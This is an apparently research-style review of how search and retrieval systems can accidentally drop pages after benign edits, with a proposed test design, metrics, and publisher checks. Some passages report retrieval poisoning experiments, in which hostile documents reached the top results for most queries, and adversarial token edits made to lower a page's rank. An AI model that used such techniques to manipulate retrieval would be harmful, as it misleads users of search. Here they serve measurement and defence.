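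Tests on live AI search engines are harder to interpret. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented six topics, published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese website, and tested whether ten AI search platforms cited them. Citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20, but ChatGPT and Qwen never cited the articles. The researchers used a different topic for each number of articles because, if they had added articles to a single topic over time, they couldn't have separated the effect of having more articles from the effect of giving the engines more time to index them. Differences between the topics may explain part of the increase, however, so the researchers call the result an association.

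*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measures how citations vary over time, and separates the influence of the website and the page from chance and gradual drift. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, and retrieval explained 32% of the variation studied. Most of the variation was repeatable, but the measured properties of the pages didn't explain it, and it changed over weeks. An owner who compares a page's citations before and after a small edit could easily mistake this drift for an effect of the edit.

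### Pages that few queries can reach

Some pages hardly ever appear in search results, whether or not anyone edits them. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed a way to measure this. In its simplest form, the retrievability of a document d is

r(d) = Σ o_q × f(k_dq, c), summed over all queries q in a large set

Here o_q is the weight of query q, for example how often people use it, and k_dq is the document's rank for that query. f equals 1 if the rank is c or better and 0 otherwise. If every query has a weight of 1, r(d) is the number of queries that return the document in the top c. A companion paper, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, takes the idea from transport planning, where accessibility means how easily people can reach a place.

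Many documents will inevitably have low retrievability if the set of queries is small. Li and colleagues' tests each used about 100 questions and counted the top 50 results for each, so at most about 5,000 documents could appear, from collections of at least 50,000. About nine in ten documents therefore had to be missing from the results, whichever retriever was used. A low score is more worrying if the set includes queries that the document should answer.

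Retrievability also affects how much it matters when an edit removes a page from a query's results. The loss is small if 400 queries return the page, but if only two do, the page loses half its reach, or more if the lost query is the more common one.

Website statistics record only the pages visitors reach, so they can't reveal pages that were hard to find from the start. Jahani (2024), in *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content*, notes that most studies of how people use digital libraries rely on such records or on user studies, neither of which examines whether search can retrieve the content.

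### Removal by a page setting

A single setting, the noindex rule, can remove a page from search. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops a page from its results entirely once its crawler finds the rule, even if other sites link to the page. Readers normally don't see the rule, which can be a tag in the page's code or part of the HTTP header, the information a server sends along with a page.

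Site owners sometimes add the rule by accident. In a blog post about one such mistake, chadburgess (2011) reports that the pages took about five days to drop out of the index and two to three days to return to normal levels after the correction. One page came back at a lower rank, and chadburgess could not tell whether the mistake or an unrelated change in the rankings had caused the drop.

Recovery can also take longer. The forum post *Accidental site de-index from Google and long road to recovery* summarises a 2019 case study by Jeff Baker in which someone mistakenly added noindex to every page of a site, and the pages returned only gradually.

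A noindex rule, which keeps a page out of search results, can appear even when nobody edits the page. In the forum thread *Site disappeared from search engines*, the owner of a site with thousands of users a day reports that it vanished from Google after a move to a new server. The owner had not at first marked the new server as the public version of the site. Google's tool for site owners listed the reason as "Excluded by 'noindex' tag", but the owner could not see such a tag.

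Because this kind of removal doesn't depend on a score, the page disappears for every query once Google has processed the rule, however relevant the page is and however weak its competitors are. The owner can trace the cause by checking the code and the header, or by using Google's tool, which shows the reason. Once the rule is removed, the page can return.

A shift in a page's embedding leaves no such trace. It may remove the page from the results for some queries but not others, depending on the margin for each query, which the owner can't see. No tool reports that a new footer or a reworded sentence was responsible. Undoing the edit may not show whether it was the cause, because the engine or the competing pages may have changed in the meantime.

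None of these studies and reports contains a confirmed case of a live search engine dropping a page because of a harmless change to its wording or formatting. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a page's owner would have little chance of proving that the change was the cause.

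## How to test a retriever for accidental suppression

A researcher can test for accidental suppression directly by editing one document in a collection, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the queries that used to return the document still do. Two robustness studies from April 2026 changed queries instead, and neither edited a relevant document.

### What the two studies tested

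*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested eight neural retrievers on queries from four datasets. The researchers added a typo, swapped two words, replaced a word with a synonym, paraphrased the query or removed its stop words, then measured the percentage fall in nDCG@10. On MS MARCO, a typo lowered the score by about 42% for Contriever and 17% for BGE-M3, but only 6–12% for three general-purpose retrievers based on large language models. Paraphrasing lowered it by 13–20% on MS MARCO, where queries average 6 words, and by about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average nearly 18. This fits the paper's point that a small change matters less in a longer query, so similar edits may matter even less in documents, which are longer still.

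On the document side, the researchers added 10 or 50 hostile documents to each collection and counted the queries that returned at least one of them in the top 20. With 50 documents and full access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 89–99.5% of queries for Contriever and on none for GTE. Hostile documents made for one retriever succeeded against another on fewer than 1% of queries. This experiment measures whether new documents enter the results, not whether an edited document drops out. For documents, the study's guidelines for future tests also cover only attacks.

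Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, compared 14 retrievers on the 12 tasks of BRIGHT. They tested four with paraphrased queries, queries with one to three synonyms, queries with one or two unrelated tokens, and longer or shorter versions of the query. The table gives nDCG@10 after the change divided by nDCG@10 before it.

| Retriever | Synonyms | Unrelated tokens |
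|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| BGE | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| ReasonIR | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The fourth retriever, E5-Mistral, kept 94% of its score with unrelated tokens.

ReasonIR, which was in both studies, was among the retrievers that best resisted hostile documents, which reached its top 20 for less than 4% of queries. But synonyms in queries lowered its score by 22%. A retriever can therefore resist an attack and still be sensitive to harmless changes, so a test for accidental suppression has to use benign edits.

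### The procedure

The test needs a collection with human relevance judgments and a retriever whose settings stay fixed.

1. Choose pairs of a query and a relevant document. Most should be inside the top k, with some just outside it.
2. Record each document's score, rank and margin.
3. Edit one document and put the new version through the same text extraction, chunking and embedding as the original.
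4. Replace the original in the index, leave all other documents unchanged and run the query again.
5. Record the new score and rank, then restore the original before the next edit.

Replacing the original with its edited version avoids the problem in SAGE, where altered copies competed with the documents they came from. Editing one document at a time also matters. Li and colleagues attacked all the relevant documents at once, so a document whose score fell could keep its rank if the scores of other relevant documents fell too. Bian and colleagues came closer to the design needed here. For each question, they searched a pool containing the old version of every article except the one being tested, which appeared in either its old or its new version.

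With a dense retriever and exact search, each trial takes little compute because the other documents' embeddings don't change. The researcher only needs to embed the edited document and compare its score with the stored scores of the rest.

The choice of pairs can strongly affect the result. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured how often queries are lost when a newer retriever replaces BM25. A query counted as lost if BM25 found a relevant passage in the top ten and the new retriever did not. The table gives the share of queries lost with BGE as the new retriever, grouped by where BM25 ranked its first relevant passage.

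| Collection | Rank 1 | Ranks 2–5 | Ranks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 3.6% | 10.3% | 20.0% |
| Natural Questions | 4.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

The overall loss on HotpotQA was only 2.2% because three quarters of the queries started at rank 1. A sample with equal numbers from the three starting-rank groups would have given about 4.2%. Researchers who pick extra pairs near the cutoff, where exits are easier to observe, should reweight their results to match the real distribution of starting ranks.

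### The edits to compare

Each document goes through five treatments, which researchers call the arms of an experiment.

| Arm | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Nothing, but the software indexes the document again | Noise from re-indexing |
| Formatting only | Spacing, markup or heading style | Effect of appearance with the same words |
| Human copy-edit | Wording, taken from a real revision | Effect of ordinary editing |
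| Random tokens | Tokens chosen by chance | Effect of any change of that size and position |
| Deliberate edit | Tokens chosen to lower the rank | Harm that a change of that size can do |

With exact search, there should be almost no exits in the no-edit arm. Bian and colleagues cut each old version into chunks twice and treated any difference as a fault in their software. Abdallah and colleagues embedded all the BRIGHT documents from scratch and searched them exactly. Their average scores matched the published ones for all eight models they could compare, and scores on single tasks nearly always differed by less than 0.5 points out of 100. But a few documents can cross the cutoff even when averages are stable, so the test should record individual pairs in the no-edit arm.

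Approximate search adds more noise. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that HNSW indexes can depend on the order in which documents are added. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling that order raised accuracy on one collection by 2.0 points on average, and by 3.7 points at the least thorough search setting. On another collection, the gain was 0.1 points. A researcher should run the test with exact search first, to isolate the effect of the text, and then repeat it with several rebuilds of the live system's index.

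Small changes to settings can also push documents out of the top results. When Irankhah and Arif lowered BM25's k1 from 1.5 to 1.2, 20 (1.3%) of the 1,600 Natural Questions queries that had a relevant passage in the top ten lost it. On HotpotQA, 9 of 6,484 such queries (0.1%) did. If a software update changes a setting between the two runs, the researcher could mistake the effect of that change for the effect of an edit.

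Revision histories can supply the human copy-edits. Bian and colleagues list three collections of revised texts, arXivEdits, IteraTeR and ARIES, but used Wikipedia for their retrieval test because it provides the exact text of both versions. When they compared two versions of a scientific paper in a pilot, differences in how the software handled citations made unedited passages look changed. With such errors, the copy-edit arm would measure the effects of text extraction rather than those of copy-editing.

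The edits in each arm should match in size and position. If a copy-editor replaces 12 tokens in the third paragraph, the random and deliberate edits should also replace 12 tokens there. Formatting changes are harder to match because they may alter markup but no words, so the researcher can match the number of tokens that differ after text extraction. Li and colleagues took about 23 seconds per document to find ten harmful tokens, so 1,000 documents would take less than seven hours at that speed.

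Results should also be broken down by edit size, because a single average can hide differences between small and large edits. When Abrishamchian and colleagues did this for their meaning-reversing edits, the share of pairs in which BM25 scored the original higher fell from 84% for the smallest edits to about 61% when more than a quarter of the text had changed.

Finally, people need to confirm that the edits are benign. At least two readers should judge whether the edited document still answers the query as well as the original did. They shouldn't know which arm the document came from or whether it dropped in rank, since readers who know it dropped may look for a reason in the text. Edits that removed or changed the answer belong in a separate group. A few wrong judgments can matter when exits are rare. In Bian and colleagues' study, changing one label would have moved a result by 0.4–1.7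 percentage points, as much as some of the differences between chunkers.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Score change | How far the edit moved the score | Whether the document crossed the cutoff |
| Rank change | How many places the document moved | That one place matters more at the cutoff than elsewhere |
| Exit rate | Share of pairs in the top k that fall out | Falls within the top k, and gains by other pairs |
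| Entry rate | Share of pairs outside the top k that move in | Exits |
| Overlap of result lists | How similar the two lists are | Which document moved |
| Average nDCG | Overall quality of the ranking | Losses that gains cancel out |

A change in score is easiest to interpret as a fraction of the document's margin above the cutoff. MacAvaney and colleagues' threshold, the typical gap between neighbouring documents, gives a sense of scale but doesn't account for the cutoff.

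Researchers should calculate the edited document's score directly rather than read it from a results list, because the list omits any document that fell below its cutoff. One comparison by Abrishamchian and colleagues included only pairs in which both versions appeared in the same top 1,000 results, which for BM25 was 26,824 of about 63,000 pairs. In a test of suppression, the same filter would exclude the worst cases.

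The exit rate is similar to a measure used in machine learning. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an item that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, and divides the number of flips by the total number of items. Irankhah and Arif divide only by the items that the old system got right, as the exit rate does. When the dense retriever E5 replaced BM25 on Natural Questions, 63 queries lost their relevant passages, which is 1.8% of all 3,452 queries but 3.9% of the 1,600 for which BM25 had retrieved them. Another 1,422 queries gained a relevant passage, so the average still improved greatly.

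Irankhah and Arif count queries, but a test of edits should track the edited document itself, because a query can still succeed by retrieving another relevant document. The difference can be large. On HotpotQA with BGE, 2.2% of queries lost all their relevant passages from the top ten. When every relevant passage had to be there, 13.7% of the queries on which BM25 had succeeded failed.

The overlap of result lists can give a misleading picture of exits. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) describes rank-biased overlap as a weighted average of the agreement between two lists at each depth:

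RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(i − 1) × A_i, summed over depths i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here A_i is the share of the top i results that the lists have in common, and p sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. With p = 0.9, swapping the first two results gives an overlap of 0.90, while swapping the tenth and eleventh gives 0.996, even though only the second swap removes a document from the top ten. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that the way researchers handle tied scores can also change the overlap substantially.

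Average nDCG can rise when a document disappears. As *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) notes, DCG is a sum with one term for each relevant document, so gains and losses can offset each other. If two queries each have one relevant document, and one document moves from second place to first while the other drops out of the top ten from tenth place, the first query's nDCG@10 rises by 0.37 and the second's falls by 0.29. The average goes up, although the second query has lost its only relevant result. The same paper avoids this cancelling between queries by measuring the absolute change in each query.

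Counting how many queries improve and how many get worse also helps, because an average can hide the declines. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) cites an experiment by Benham and Culpepper in which merging several rankings improved the results for 142 queries and worsened them for 21.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs that all start in the top ten. The figures below are invented, and the example omits the copy-edit arm for brevity. The 95% ranges are Wilson intervals, a standard method that works for rates close to zero.

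| Edit | Exits | Exit rate | 95% range | Excess over re-indexing (percentage points) | Share of the deliberate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (re-indexing) | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.2% | – | – |
| Formatting only | 20 | 2% | 1.3–3.1% | 1.5 | 13% |
| Random tokens | 30 | 3% | 2.1–4.3% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Deliberate edit | 120 | 12% | 10.1–14.2% | 11.5 | 100% |

After subtracting the re-indexing rate, formatting accounts for 1.5 points and deliberate edits for 11.5, so formatting does about an eighth as much harm. The random-token results suggest that roughly a fifth of the deliberate edits' effect comes simply from changing that many tokens, and the rest from which tokens were chosen.

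The ranges for formatting and random tokens overlap, but every arm uses the same pairs, so the researcher can compare the two arms pair by pair. McNemar's test, which Irankhah and Arif also used, counts only the pairs that exit in one arm and not the other. If all 20 formatting exits also occur with random tokens, the remaining ten exits occur only with random tokens, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tests. If the two arms share no exits, the split is 20 against 30, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance in about one test in five. The exit rates are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to keep the result for each pair.

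These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but one sensitive document can cause several exits if several queries share it. The researcher can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole documents, as Bian and colleagues did with articles, and checking how much the result varies.

### When a test finds no exits

A small test can easily miss a rare problem. If the true exit rate is 1%, 300 independent trials will still show no exits about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if n independent trials show no exits, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials.

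On a site with a million edits, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 exits, even if each edited page mattered for only one query. The true number could be zero, since 1% is only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to 100 exits per million edits would take about 30,000 trials with no exits. Small differences between averages call for similar caution. Bian and colleagues found that recall differed by less than two points between chunkers, but warn that their results "do not establish equivalence".

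### Average edits and worst edits

A researcher who tries many harmless-looking variants of an edit and reports the worst one is measuring vulnerability to attack rather than to accidents, because attackers also try variants until one does damage.

Suppose that each formatting change has a 2% chance of removing a document, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n changes removes it is

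1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 13% for 7 variants, 18% for 10 and 64% for 50. Even the figure for 7 variants is higher than the 12% for a deliberate edit in the invented example. The average edit is equally safe in each case, so the increase comes only from the number of attempts.

The variants won't be independent in practice, because a document with a tiny margin may drop out after almost any edit, while one with a large margin survives them all. If the same 2% of documents drop out every time, the worst-of-50 rate is still 2%. A useful report gives the average over all variants, the worst of n, and the value of n. The average estimates the effect of one ordinary edit, and the worst case shows how many documents an unlucky edit or an attacker could hide. Deliberate edits should be measured the same way, because comparing the worst of 50 benign edits with a single attack would exaggerate the danger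 of accidents.

### Checks after an edit

Before changing a page, a publisher can save the old version, the text that an extraction program gets from it, and its rank for a fixed list of queries for later comparison. The list should include queries for which the page ranks near the bottom of the first page of results, since those are likely to show a loss first. A search for the exact title may still find the page long after other queries have stopped finding it.

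After the edit, the publisher can extract the text again and compare it with the earlier version, looking for missing paragraphs, new invisible characters, stray code and headings that have turned into ordinary text. They can also check for an accidental noindex rule. Once the search engine has processed the new version, the publisher can repeat the saved queries on several days, because a single search may reflect a temporary change.

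A publisher redesigning thousands of pages can change a random half first. Updates to the search engine and shifts in what people search for should affect both halves about equally, so if noticeably more of the redesigned pages drop out of the results, the redesign is the likely cause. This gives much stronger evidence than comparing one page before and after its redesign.

A search operator can run the same comparison inside the system. Irankhah and Arif provide a program that takes saved results from before and after a change and lists which queries kept, gained or lost their relevant documents. The number of losses should trigger an alert, as well as a fall in the average. The top result's score is a poor substitute for this list. Abdallah and colleagues tested how well that score separated successful queries from failed ones in 14 retrievers, and it got between 0.51 and 0.61, where 0.5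 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When an edited document disappears, the operator can trace the cause in stages:

- If exact search finds the document and the live index doesn't, the approximate index is at fault.
- If exact search also misses it, the operator can compare the extracted text before and after the edit. Lost or added text that nobody intended points to extraction.
- If the text is right, a comparison of the chunks shows whether a boundary now cuts through the answer.
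- If the chunks are also sound, putting the old version back in a test copy of the index shows whether the edit itself lowered the score too far.

In AI search, the operator should also check whether the final answer got worse. Irankhah and Arif tested this on HotpotQA, where 143 queries lost their relevant passages when BGE replaced BM25. For each of these queries, they gave a language model the top ten passages from each retriever. The model answered only 24 of the queries correctly with BM25's passages, and it got all 24 wrong with BGE's. Those 24 are the losses to repair first, although the other 119 might matter to a better model or to a person reading the results.
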